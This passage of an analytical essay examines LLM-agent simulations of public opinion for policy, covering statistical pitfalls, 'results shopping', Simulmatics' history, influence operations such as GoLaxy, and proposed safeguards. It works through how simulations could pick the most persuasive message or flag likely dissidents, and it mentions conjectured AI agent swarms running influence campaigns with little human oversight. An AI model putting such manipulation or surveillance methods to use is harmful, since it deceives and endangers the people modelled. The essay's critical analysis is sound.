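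The p-value here tests only whether the model's responses to the two prompts differ by more than its own noise. With enough agents, the difference will almost always be significant, because language models react even to changes that should not matter. In one experiment, bullet points lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. With a million agents at each fare, a gap of 0.2 points would be as significant as the two-point gap was with 10,000. A larger survey of riders would also detect smaller differences, but these would be differences among riders rather than in the model's responses.

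*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an essay in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, cites the study by Bisbee and colleagues that used American election surveys. Of the relationships estimated from simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in real people's answers. Nearly a third of these, or about 15% of all the relationships tested, pointed in the opposite direction.

Trying many versions of a simulation creates another problem. Suppose a policy has no effect and an analyst tests it in 20 independent configurations, counting any p-value below 5% as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one produces a false finding is

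1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Five language models and four persona wordings are enough to make 20 configurations, and the analyst could run them all in an afternoon. Repeating a survey of real people 20 times would take months and a large budget.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the analyst would count only p-values below 0.25%, and the chance of any false finding would fall to about 5%. Readers can apply this correction only if they know about all 20 tests.

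Even then, the correction accounts only for chance, and each configuration may also have its own bias. Suppose the policy has no effect on real people, but the biases of the 20 configurations follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The most favourable configuration would typically show an effect of about 5.6 points, however many agents it contained. Repeating the run would not expose the error, because the bias comes from the design. A second result near 5.6 points would make the false finding look stronger.

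### Explanations that fit any answer

Agents can also explain their decisions, which makes a result feel better supported. A simulated night worker might write that an extra fifty cents each way is more than she can afford. Whether this is evidence depends on what the model would have written otherwise:

odds after reading = odds before × P(explanation if the claim is true) / P(explanation if the claim is false)

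Suppose a model would produce an equally convincing complaint 90% of the time whether or not most night workers would stop riding. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so a complaint shouldn't change the odds that they would. A city official who reads fifty such complaints may feel much more certain without having learned anything about night workers.

Torkayesh and colleagues, who simulated German opinion on phasing out petrol cars, do not treat individual agents' explanations as objective evidence and look only at patterns across the group. The Carnegie Mellon team found that agents still sounded realistic when their simulated surroundings lacked detail, so officials struggled to judge which results could inform a decision. In a commentary for Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing warn that AI output can look confident and data-driven even when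 the profiles behind it are incomplete or out of date.

An explanation is useful when it leads someone to a fact outside the model. An Echo user can look for the focus-group remark behind an objection, and that remark is evidence because a real person made it. At Carnegie Mellon, a planner noticed that all the simulated agents walked at the same speed, which prompted a question about people with disabilities. The planner knew from outside the simulation that they might need an exit with a ramp.

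### Choosing the answer first

A sponsor can choose a configuration that produces the result it wants. If language models give different predictions about whether a higher fare would raise revenue, a transport authority that wants the increase can commission a simulation that uses a model predicting a gain. It can describe the personas as "regular commuters", which may make them less likely to stop using the service. It can also offer them a choice between the higher fare and losing the night bus, and then report that most residents accept the increase. Every number in the report would come from a genuine run, but outsiders would not know about the runs the authority discarded unless a rule required it to disclose them all.

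Novelli and colleagues call the practice of commissioning simulations until one gives the preferred answer "results shopping". They expect it to tempt rival factions within parties, and note that people in Britain's Labour Party have selectively used or leaked findings from human focus groups to win internal arguments. Pollsters of real people can manufacture results too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one pollster admitted moving some respondents' support to a different candidate in a Florida primary because the original results didn't fit its view of the race. The sponsor of a simulation can get a similar result without falsifying anything, by rewording a persona.

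A sponsor could also publish a simulated poll as though real people had answered it. In the nearest documented case, from March 2026, the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses without at first saying that it came from Aaru's simulated people. Key describes a missing label and does not suggest that anyone rigged the result. Median and Wedgewood did set out to deceive, but they did so by inventing data. Documented cases of manufactured simulations are few, and none of these shows a sponsor tuning LLM agents to justify a policy. The practice may be rare, or it may seldom come to light because discarded runs are easy to hide.

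The pollster Wedgewood took money from donors for crowd-funded polls and gave fraudulent raw data to FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes how the firm confessed five days later, after the site asked for comment on its investigation. A language model could make an invented poll more convincing by simulating a thousand respondents whose individual answers all seem coherent. Investigators could still look for signs of simulation, because simulated answers usually vary less than real ones and often combine opinions in unrealistic ways.

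### A dispute over values

Even an accurate and honestly conducted simulation can displace a political argument. Suppose it correctly predicts that a higher fare will raise $1 million a year for evening buses in the suburbs, and that 300 night workers will lose an affordable way to get to work. No further simulation can establish whether the evening buses justify that loss, because the answer depends on what the city thinks it owes each group.

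Now suppose the council receives only a ranking by "net benefit". To produce it, someone had to price each worker's loss. At $3,000 a year, the total loss is $900,000 and the fare rise ranks higher. Raising the price to $4,000 brings the total to $1.2 million and reverses the ranking. A night worker could argue at a council meeting that $3,000 is too low, but only if she knew about the figure.

Luo and colleagues argue that simulations can recast such disputes as technical questions, and so move authority from accountable politicians to modelling teams and whoever pays them. Council members who do not understand the model cannot challenge it, so its output replaces their judgement instead of informing it. Simulated opinion may also hide a dispute. In Smith's test at Pew, nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer to some questions on which real opinion was more divided. A council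 that saw such a result might see no need to debate the question.

People may also object to a correct prediction of their views. Pereira and Xing imagine telling citizens that nobody asked for their opinion but that a model predicts what they would probably say. Many would reasonably doubt that anyone had heard them. In a real consultation, they could propose an option that was not listed or change their minds after listening to a neighbour.

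British ministers already seem to test budget ideas by leaking them, which can end in an embarrassing retreat. Key suggests that a simulated public could let them test ideas in private. That would spare them the embarrassment, but it would take away people's chance to object before the decision. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, warns in the podcast that if political leaders get their picture of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, real opinion may begin to follow it, because leaders help to shape what the public thinks about.

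Some designs keep the value judgements visible. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to estimate how far different policies would reduce harms from AI. They combined its estimates with public participants' evaluations and experts' estimates of cost, then searched for good combinations of policies under different weightings of the three. Readers can see which policies do well only if cost matters most. Barnett and colleagues offer the results as a starting point for deliberation. The model's estimates still depend on judgements about what counts as harm, but readers can debate how to weigh harm, cost and public preference.

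### Compared with current practice

Defenders of simulations reply that officials already rely on guesses, often weak ones. The Carnegie Mellon planners described meetings in which they and the police looked at a map and decided where to send officers, without working out how long it would take or how people would react. One said their exercises assume a "blank human", with everyone behaving the same way. Human focus groups are imperfect too, since they typically have six to ten participants who were not randomly selected. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* argues that a language model will often predict poll answers at least as well as a human political expert. On this view, a council that rejects a simulation for being imperfect and then relies on a hunch is holding the simulation to a stricter standard.

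A simulation should be compared with current practice, and it does not always do better. Verasight's simulation of the 2026 Senate races was less accurate than the polling averages, so a campaign that could afford polls was better off with them. For predicting the effect of a new fare, the only alternative to a simulation may be a planner's guess. There is little evidence on which is better, though experts roughly matched GPT-4 in Hewitt's survey experiments. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes an independent validation of Simile's agents by the polling company Gallup, but that validation covers survey answers, not what people do when a policy changes.

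The comparison also has to include how officials use each forecast. Suppose a planner's guess about ridership is typically wrong by 4 points and a simulation's forecast by 3. A council that knows the guess is weak may try the new fare on a few routes first and drop it if too many riders leave. If the same council skips the trial because it trusts the simulation's charts and decimal places, it could make a worse decision even though the forecast is more accurate.

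## How simulations can be used against the people they model

An operator can use an accurate forecast against bus riders, whereas a council that trusts a bad forecast too much can hurt them by mistake. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that few people would object to losing the night bus if the operator announced the cut in August, when many residents are away. The operator waits until August, and the riders lose their bus without a chance to argue for it.

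### One model, opposite aims

In the crowd example from Luo and colleagues, a simulation estimates how people at a large event would move in an emergency. A safety planner looks for the conditions under which the crowd gets out fastest. Someone who wants to cause harm can use the same map and agents to look for the conditions under which it gets out slowest. The planner's list of weak points is the most useful result of the simulation, but also the one that would do the most harm if it leaked.

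Suppose a model that simulates immigrants' responses to policy correctly predicts that 30% of immigrant patients would stop visiting clinics if the clinics shared records with immigration officials. A health department would treat the missed appointments as a harm and keep the records separate, but a government that wants immigrants to leave could see them as progress.

Luo and colleagues' explanation, that the user has power over the people simulated, fits the immigration example well, since many immigrants cannot vote the government out. It fits the crowd example less well, because an attacker usually has less power than the event's organisers. In both examples, though, someone other than the developer controls the simulation and wants a different outcome, so the developer's good intentions offer little protection once someone else has a copy.

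Luo and colleagues also warn that leaders could cite forecasts to justify harsher border controls or unequal treatment of particular national, ethnic or religious groups. Even an inaccurate forecast could serve this purpose if it looked scientific. Better validation would help critics expose such forecasts.

### The simulated electorate of 1960

Ed Greenfield, an advertising man, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in 1959 to predict human behaviour by computer. The historian Jill Lepore explains in Data & Society's *We Don't Want the Program* that the company started with elections because voting was one of the few kinds of behaviour with plenty of data. It sold simulations of voters, first to the Democratic National Committee and then to John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign.

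Simulmatics scientists sorted voters into 480 types and political issues into 52 clusters, according to an extract from Lepore's work in History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. A campaign could then simulate how each type would respond to a possible move by the candidate. The model drew on 100,000 voter surveys, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. That is an average of about 208 per type, and fewer for any issue that some surveys left out. A silicon sample also combines the behaviour of many types of people, but it gets that behaviour from a language model, so it can produce an answer even where no survey exists.

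The founders of Simulmatics believed that with enough data and good enough code, they could one day predict everything and steer people with targeted messages. Newspapers called the computer Kennedy's "secret weapon", but they overstated its effect, according to the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN*. The campaign publicly denied using it. Kennedy won by so little that almost any help could have been decisive, but there is no way to know whether Simulmatics' work was.

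The model also became outdated quickly. Abelson (1978), who had worked on the issue clusters with the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that the issues that change people's votes differ over time. Few people in 1970 could have known that trust in government would be a major issue in 1976, or that a cluster of issues including campus dissent and racial unrest would nearly disappear by then.

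Simulmatics began with a study of Black voters, which Greenfield hoped would persuade the Democrats to take a stronger position on civil rights. By the mid-1960s it was struggling, because it lacked the data to do most of its projects well and computers were slow and expensive. In 1965 it opened an office in Saigon, where it collected and analysed the opinions of South Vietnamese peasants for the US Department of Defense. Most of the scientists who had helped found the company refused to go. It also tried to predict race riots in the United States. The Vietnam work was extremely controversial, and the company went bankrupt in 1970.

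Lepore describes the founders as idealists who did not think about the implications of their work. The Democratic Party had to win Black voters' support, but the peasants had no say over the department that was paying to study them. In the history *SimPolitics* (MIT Press, 2026), McKelvey looks for connections between American attempts to simulate elections and attempts to simulate international affairs. Simulmatics moved from elections to international affairs within six years.

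Eugene Burdick, a political theorist who had once worked for Greenfield, turned down a job at Simulmatics and attacked its simulation in a novel, *The 480*. In Lepore's account, he feared that campaigns would write a separate message for each type of voter, so that nobody would hear a proposal addressed to everyone. His objection applied even if the simulation worked, because a more accurate simulation would make this problem worse.

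### Picking the best of a hundred messages

Simulmatics may have been a poor guide to what voters would do, but a persuader can profit from a simulation that would be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the bus operator drafts 100 announcements of a service cut and wants the one that provokes the fewest objections. It tests them all on a simulated public. Let r be the correlation between the simulated and real effects of the announcements. If both follow a bell curve, an announcement that scores x standard deviations above average in the simulation will on average be r × x above average in reality. The best of 100 random scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so

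average gain from picking the simulated winner = 2.5 × r standard deviations

With r = 0.2, the simulation explains only 4% of the variation between announcements, yet the operator gains half a standard deviation by using it to choose one. Suppose a typical announcement lowers the share of residents who object by 1 percentage point, and the standard deviation between announcements is 0.4 points. The chosen announcement then lowers it by 1.2 points on average. In a city of 500,000 adults, the extra 0.2 points means 1,000 fewer objectors. The chosen announcement has about a 30% chance of doing worse than a typical one, but on average it still reduces objections more.

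The simulation would badly mislead a council that wants to know the size of the effect. If the simulated effects have the same average and spread as the real ones, the winning announcement's predicted effect is 2.0 points, while its real effect averages 1.2. The announcement ranked first partly because the simulation's error happened to raise its predicted effect. The simulation therefore exaggerates the winner's advantage over a typical announcement fivefold, even though its predictions for all 100 announcements are right on average.

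The gain, in standard deviations, depends more on r than on the number of options:

| Announcements to choose from | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the power of any real campaign. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the results of Hewitt's survey experiments, but those experiments differed widely, and telling apart 100 versions of one message is probably harder. Selecting the best message also helps only if some versions would change more minds than others.

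A simulation doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful to people who can tolerate being wrong often, including the market manipulators discussed earlier. Someone who gets only one attempt, or who would be exposed by a failed one, needs more accuracy.

### Influence operations

Language models can write persuasive propaganda. A 2024 study cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) found their text nearly as persuasive to Americans as material from real foreign propaganda campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory work in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. These results don't show how much more persuasive the text would become if propagandists first tested it on a simulated audience.

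The most detailed reports of a plan to simulate target audiences concern GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson published its leaked files through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*, and the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab analysed all 399 pages. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), one project was meant to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and to create at least 100 virtual personas that could interact in three languages. Another was meant to sort people in Taiwanese news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures, with at least 1,000 key people in each group.

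The plan seems to use personas both to simulate an audience and to pose online as members of it. The same work can serve both purposes, because a language model that can answer questions as a Taiwanese voter can also post as one.

The files are much better evidence of what GoLaxy planned and offered than of what it achieved. Some appear to be a pitch to senior officials of the academy, and pitches usually make a product look better than it is. Axios could not independently verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation of direct government control, although the files list Chinese military and government bodies as clients. In a statement quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Doublethink Lab confidently linked four social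 media accounts to GoLaxy, far fewer than the hundreds described in the files.

In 2025, The Intercept obtained a list of technology that US Special Operations Command wanted to buy over the next five to seven years. The list includes software for testing campaigns on replicas of individuals and groups, and "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could test different scenarios. It doesn't show that such a system exists. A spokesman said that the command's online operations do not target the American public, and that Pentagon rules require human oversight of AI.

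Supporters see such tools as a defence. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told The Intercept that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that the same capabilities serve both offence and defence. A model that predicts which rumours would spread in a town could help officials prepare a correction, but it could also help someone else decide which rumour to spread.

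Other uses remain conjecture. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI agents that would keep lasting identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They suggest that swarms might map communities, tailor messages to each one, and run millions of small tests on live audiences. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) still reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. A political scientist and a legal scholar quoted by Equality by Lot (2023) described a thought experiment called "Clogger", a system that would focus on every voter individually with the sole aim of getting its candidate elected.

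A government could use the same predictions to repress people instead of persuading them. GoLaxy's files also describe systems for monitoring people in Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang as a security problem. With a good simulation of such a population, a government could look for the restrictions that would provoke the least protest, or for the people whose absence would most weaken a protest. The reports on GoLaxy do not show a government doing this with LLM agents.

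### Twins of identifiable people

GoLaxy's database reportedly held detailed files on 170 Taiwanese politicians, which included their religious background, and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every resident of Taiwan. Goldstein told The Record that older campaigns used 10 or 20 variables and broad types of people, such as single mothers in Michigan. GoLaxy reportedly made each persona for a single target.

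Whoever holds the data behind a twin can lose it, as with any personal file. A twin adds another risk because its owner can use it to guess things the person never disclosed. For example, a rider who answers 500 questions about travel and shopping has not agreed to answer questions about religion or protest, and could refuse if a pollster asked them. The twin's owner can put those questions to a language model repeatedly without the rider knowing.

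How much a simulation reveals about a person depends on the question. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the answers of digital twins and those of the real people they modeled, but the correlation was 0.555 on a question about feeling a lack of control.

Suppose a government flags the tenth of residents whose twins appear most hostile to it. If hostility and the twins' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, about 17% of the people flagged belong to the most hostile tenth, compared with 10% if the government flagged people at random. With a correlation of 0.555, the figure is about 36%. In either case, the government would wrongly suspect most of the people it flagged. But the more accurate twins would expose about twice as many hostile people, who may have kept their hostility to themselves.

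Removing names protects people only partly. One persona in the bus simulation was a 58-year-old hospital cleaner who changes buses on the way to a 5 a.m. shift. If she were based on a real rider, her colleagues would probably recognise her from that description. People also cannot fully protect themselves by staying out of a study, because anyone with a few facts about them, from a loyalty card or a public profile, can write a persona, though it may be much less accurate than a twin built from an interview.

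### Whether simulation adds to older methods

A sceptic can point out that people who want to manipulate the public already have polls, field tests and advertising data, all of which measure real people. An advertiser can see within hours which version of a message gets more clicks. Clicks are an imperfect measure of persuasion, but they don't depend on how accurately a language model simulates the audience.

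The record of online propaganda also suggests that choosing the right words is often not the main difficulty. According to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, so measuring opinions and turnout may miss some of its effects. In 2024, OpenAI reported on Iranian, Chinese and Russian operations that used its tools and found none particularly successful. GoLaxy's own documents describe building convincing fake accounts as a bottleneck. A simulated audience would not have solved the problem of reaching real people.

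Simulation could make testing cheaper and easier to hide. In the example of 100 announcements, the real effects had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. To rank the announcements as well as the simulation with r = 0.2, the operator would have to show each one to about 650 residents, or 65,000 people in all, and ask whether they object. A large advertiser could afford that, but a small group might not. If the announcements' effects differed more, a much smaller test would be enough and the simulation would save less.

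A test on 65,000 people is also hard to keep secret. Some may complain or talk to a journalist, and platforms look for suspiciously similar activity across accounts. A simulation on a private computer leaves no posts to find. Secrecy matters most to people whose plans would fail if the public heard of them early. A health service testing vaccination reminders would gain little from secrecy.

A government could also simulate people who would refuse to talk to it. Simulmatics needed an office in Saigon to learn what Vietnamese peasants thought, and immigrants who fear deportation are unlikely to answer a government survey. But language models often represent such groups worst, and without their answers there is nothing to check the simulation against. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in The Intercept that officials who use AI to study an unfamiliar country may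 hear what they want to hear. Schroeder and Badji raise a similar question about African languages, where gaps in training data may affect both propaganda and defences against it. A crude simulation of a minority may not help a government persuade its members, but it may still lead the government to treat them badly.

The added risk is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Benson and the researcher Renée DiResta discussed on Lawfare how hard it is to tell whether influence operations work, and isolating the effect of a simulated audience would be harder. Researchers could start with harmless messages, such as a clinic's appointment reminders. The clinic could write 100 reminders, select one using a simulation, one by staff judgment and one with a small poll, and then send each to a random group of patients. The difference in attendance would show how much the simulation adds to persuasion in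 that setting. It would not show how much an operation gains from secrecy, because the most successful secret operations would be missing from the data.

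## Conditions and safeguards proposed for policy use

A city cannot rely on good intentions to prevent misuse of a simulation, or on technical checks to catch every wrong result before it reaches officials. Luo and colleagues conclude that limits are needed on the use of simulations in consequential decisions, not on the technology itself. They propose three preconditions concerning results about marginalised groups, the participation of the people simulated, and accountability for the choices behind a result.

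### Results about marginalised groups

Critics usually object that simulations are less accurate for marginalised groups, as several tests have found, which suggests the simple remedy of collecting more data. Luo and colleagues think the deeper problem is representational harm, which comes from the way an institution portrays a group. They contrast it with allocative harm, in which a group loses money, services or opportunities. Suppose a budget paper reports that residents of a poor district have "low demand for transit". Even if the council cuts nothing that year, the city has officially described those residents as people who don't want buses, and that description carries more weight than a councillor's prejudice would because it seems to come from a neutral method.

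More ticket data would not correct the description, because ridership in a district with one bus an hour partly reflects the poor service. Luo and colleagues are right that historical records contain no independent ground truth for such groups, but their conclusion that none exists is too pessimistic about experiments. A city could run four buses an hour in a few poor districts, chosen at random, and count the riders. The first months might still mislead, since some residents will have bought cars because of the old service.

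Under this precondition, a simulation that predicts the behaviour of marginalised groups should play no significant role in a decision unless the modellers have checked it against what those groups report about their own lives, calibrated it on data the groups helped produce, and disclosed which differences within each group it cannot capture. Otherwise, they should limit the simulation to people for whom validation is feasible, and the policy record should state prominently whom the simulation leaves out.

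As worded, the requirements cover only simulations that break results down by race, income, immigration status, disability and similar traits, so a city could avoid them by publishing only a citywide average. That average would still include poor residents, but nobody could see how the policy affected them.

### Participation and consent

The second precondition is that the people being simulated take part in the work. Luo and colleagues distinguish between subjects, whom others observe and model, and participants, whose knowledge and priorities shape the work. They argue on ethical grounds that a simulation without participation takes value from people's experience and gives them no say and nothing in return. They also argue on practical grounds that people who live in a situation notice mistakes that technical reviewers miss. At Carnegie Mellon, for instance, a graduate whose parents were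 coming could have told Li and colleagues in the first meeting that the simulated stadium needed family members.

Participation should cover design, validation and interpretation. In the bus example, riders would help choose the fares to test and might insist that the simulation count missed work shifts as well as revenue. They would compare its results with their own experience. Before anyone based a recommendation on the results, riders would receive a plain-language explanation of them and of what the model cannot capture, and would have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation. Luo and colleagues do not accept a review of finished results as a substitute. Riders consulted only at that stage might find that free travel for low-income riders had never been among the options.

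They also hold that any divergence between the model's output and a community's reports is a failure of the model, which goes too far. Riders may sincerely say they would give up the bus at $2.50 and then keep riding, in which case a model that predicted they would stay was right. But riders can also describe trips they have already stopped making, which ticket records cannot show. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate both the model's output and the community's reports.

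Consent is narrower than participation because individuals give it for the use of their own data. *Code in Action*, guidance from the Insights Association, an American trade body for market researchers, warns that building synthetic respondents from survey answers may be a material change from the purpose for which people gave those answers. Consent forms should therefore mention this use. ICC/Esomar (2025), the code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar, requires researchers to respect a person's request not to reuse their data for other purposes.

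Neither rule protects people whose data the modeller never needed. Suppose 500 riders agree to let the operator build their digital twins, and the operator uses the twins to predict what 100,000 other riders will tolerate. The policy will mostly affect people who were never asked. A persona written from census totals may involve no identifiable person who could consent. Consent cannot settle what an institution may do with predictions about a group, so Luo and colleagues want the group to have a say.

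### Accountability

If a council cuts a night bus after a simulation, the council can blame the forecast, the developer can blame the personas that the transport authority supplied, and the authority can reply that the council voted for the cut. Luo and colleagues suspect that simulations are politically appealing partly because they spread responsibility in this way.

The third proposed precondition has three parts. The official record should name the party responsible for every consequential choice, including who commissioned and validated the simulation and who selected the scenarios. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation. The people affected need a formal way to contest the simulation's design and how officials use its results. Without a formal process, the right to participate would depend on the goodwill of the institution running the simulation.

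### A report on the bus simulation

To put this into practice, Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". They borrow the idea from model cards and datasheets, short standard documents that describe an AI model's performance or a dataset's origins. For the bus simulation, a short report might read as follows (all details are invented):

| Question | Answer |
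|---|---|
| Who built it? | A consultancy, for the transport authority, which proposed the fare rise |
| How, and whom did they consult? | 2,000 personas from census data, played by one language model. Twelve riders, four of them night workers, chose two of the five scenarios. The authority chose the others |
| How did anyone validate it, and why is that enough? | A university team compared it with past fare rises in three cities. Its predicted losses were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. This supports rough forecasts for rises of up to 50 cents. None of the cities had night buses |
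| Who should interpret the results? | The authority's analysts, together with the twelve riders |
| How should they use the results? | To choose a fare for a trial on a few routes, and not to forecast night ridership |
| How has anyone used it so far? | The council tried a $2.30 fare on six routes. The simulation predicted a loss of one point, and the trial showed a loss of three |

Suppose the headline forecast is a loss of two points at $2.50. A reader of this report can see that the typical error is nearly as large as the predicted loss, and may decide that the validation is not enough. The last row records a failed forecast that came after release. It is there only because Luo and colleagues want developers to keep updating the report as new users apply the simulation to new problems.

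A sponsor could still answer all six questions truthfully after running twenty configurations and keeping only the most favourable one. The third precondition is a record of how the modellers chose the scenarios, which does not cover how they chose the configuration. It would help to add a row listing every run and its result. An outside body would have to keep this list, starting before the first run, because a developer who writes it afterwards can leave runs out.

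### Whether a whole country can take part

Luo and colleagues ask for substantive input from the affected communities. Riders are fairly easy to find, but a simulation of a national income tax affects everyone. A government could get this input without consulting every citizen by drawing a panel by lot, as it does for a jury.

A random panel easily misses small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a panel of 100 contains none of its members is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With five such groups, the chance that at least one is missing is about 90%. To guarantee that these groups are included, the government would have to reserve seats, and somebody would have to decide which groups get one. Even then, one wheelchair user on the panel cannot represent the views of every wheelchair user in the country.

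Participation also takes time. A panel may need months to learn how the model works, while the simulation runs in minutes, so requiring participation removes much of the speed that made the method attractive. The delay is reasonable for a tax reform that will last twenty years, but it makes little sense for a draft announcement that an official wants to test the same day. The preconditions would presumably not cover such an announcement, since they apply to consequential decisions.

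### Leaving excluded groups out again

A government that cannot validate its simulation of a group is supposed to leave the group out of its claims. But the policy will still apply to them. Suppose a simulation covers 90% of a city's adults and predicts that the share who ride will fall by two percentage points. If the share among the other 10% falls by 20 points, the citywide loss is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points

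A council that remembers only "two points" has in effect assumed that the excluded residents will behave like everyone else.

The council would learn of this from the prominent notice that Luo and colleagues require, but would not learn how large the loss is. A range would be more useful. If the loss among the excluded residents could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, the citywide loss lies between 1.8 and 4.8 points. A council that would accept a loss of up to five points can go ahead on this criterion. If its limit is four, it has to find out more, most obviously by talking to the excluded residents.

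Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American pollsters' association AAPOR, suspect that simulated answers are least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach. If so, a city will have the strongest financial incentive to simulate the groups for which simulation is least accurate. The precondition would prevent the city from relying on those results, but the cheapest way to comply would be to leave these groups out without interviewing anyone in them. The rule therefore protects excluded groups only if the city must also gather other evidence about them.

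### Slow adoption and hostile users

Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly. Policymaking depends on trust and personal relationships, elected officials worry about decisions that voters can trace to them, and only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in a 2026 poll the paper cites. Luo and colleagues argue that slow adoption makes even voluntary guidelines more effective because it keeps the number of developers and users small. Developers also have a selfish reason to comply, because one visible failure could discredit all of them. The paper compares this to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which public sentiment took more than forty years to recover.

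The argument makes sense for researchers and officials who know each other and care about their reputations. It is weaker for companies such as Simile and Aaru, which already sell to large corporations and don't need to wait for city councils. A government that starts late may buy a product whose standards came from marketing. Public distrust can also have the opposite effect from the one Luo and colleagues hope for, because an official who fears blame for handing a decision to AI can avoid the simulation or use it without mentioning it.

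Hostile users don't need public trust. Someone planning a covert influence campaign has no reason to consult its targets or publish a report, and the preconditions give nobody the power to require either. Professional codes have the same limit. AAPOR condemned Median's invented polls two days after the firm admitted to them, and by then the numbers had spread.

People who control publication can sometimes do more. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, decided not to collect "synthetic polls". One of its examples is a release that looked like a poll and explained only at the bottom that Aaru had questioned artificial agents. The site can apply this policy to firms that have never signed a code. However, the policy works only if firms label their data honestly or an investigation finds out what they did, and Wedgewood had got fraudulent data past the site by lying about it.

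One rule in the ICC/Esomar code bears directly on manipulation. Researchers or clients who plan to act on the people they study to change their opinions or behaviour must say so before collecting the data and obtain separate consent. A campaign could not interview 1,000 voters, build simulated twins of them and then target the same voters without first getting their consent. But the rule covers action towards an individual whose data the researchers collected or analysed, so it may not stop the campaign from using the twins to persuade a million other voters who resemble those it interviewed.

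### How much to disclose

Publishing everything about a simulation could help someone misuse it. The reports that Luo and colleagues propose mostly avoid this, because a developer can answer a report's questions without releasing the model. A university could publish who built its evacuation model, how they checked it and which exit the university opened as a result, but show the ranked list of bottlenecks only to an independent reviewer. Digital twins need the same protection, since publishing them would expose the people they imitate.

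Secrecy also needs limits, or the sponsor will hide whatever is embarrassing. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guidance on the quality of official analysis, already sets some. Under this guidance, departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. They may omit a model for reasons such as national security, commercial interests, a policy still under development, or the possibility that people might change their behaviour if they knew about the model.

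That last exemption makes sense for a model that predicts tax evasion. It could also cover the bus operator that waits until August to cut the night service, since riders who knew about the simulation would change their behaviour by protesting. The exemption for unfinished policy applies while the public could still influence the result. *The AQuA Book* offers some protection by requiring the department to record internally why it is using an exemption and to agree the reason with its director of analysis, but an outside reviewer with full access would offer more.

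### Official guidance on models

*The AQuA Book* first appeared in 2015, and the 2025 edition added guidance on AI and other "black box" models, whose workings are hard to inspect. The book divides responsibility among four roles. The commissioner requests the analysis, the analyst carries it out, the assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. When a department hires a contractor, the department remains accountable. This arrangement is close to the named responsibility that Luo and colleagues want, and it is already a working standard for British officials.

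It also recommends an assumptions log. For each assumption, the log should give its effect and reliability, when and why it was made, and who signed it off. For the bus simulation with two language models, an entry might read: "Price elasticity of −0.3, measured from the choices of model A. Model B gives −2.0, which turns the expected gain in revenue into a loss. Signed off by the head of fares." A council reading this entry would know that the expected gain depended on the choice of model. But analysts can log only the assumptions they have noticed, and a language model contains far more than anyone will measure.

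The two sets of rules differ most on independence. Under *The AQuA Book*, the assurer must be independent of the analyst, but one person may otherwise fill several roles in quick or simple work. The official who commissioned a small simulation could therefore also check it, which Luo and colleagues would forbid. Complex and risky work needs more separation, up to an external audit, and an untried method needs more checking than a familiar one. By that standard, a silicon sample should get a demanding review for some years yet. None of the four roles belongs to the people the policy affects.

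European officials have a simpler tool, a leaflet by Smits, Listorti and colleagues (2023), published by the EU. It lists questions for anyone judging whether a simulation model suits a policy question and how to interpret its results. *Using models for policymaking* (2024), by the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and Sense About Science, summarises the questions as covering the data, the assumptions, the quality of the model and the reliability of its results. Elkins and Sierra report in *Citizens must be able to interrogate data-driven policy decisions* that a JRC director estimated that about one in three EU decisions rest on some form of modelling.

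The questions apply to LLM agents as well as older models, but the answers are harder to use. If an official asks about price sensitivity, the developer of an LLM simulation may truthfully answer that nobody has measured it. The official then has to decide whether to send the work back, and the questions help only if the official is willing to do so.

### What pollsters have decided
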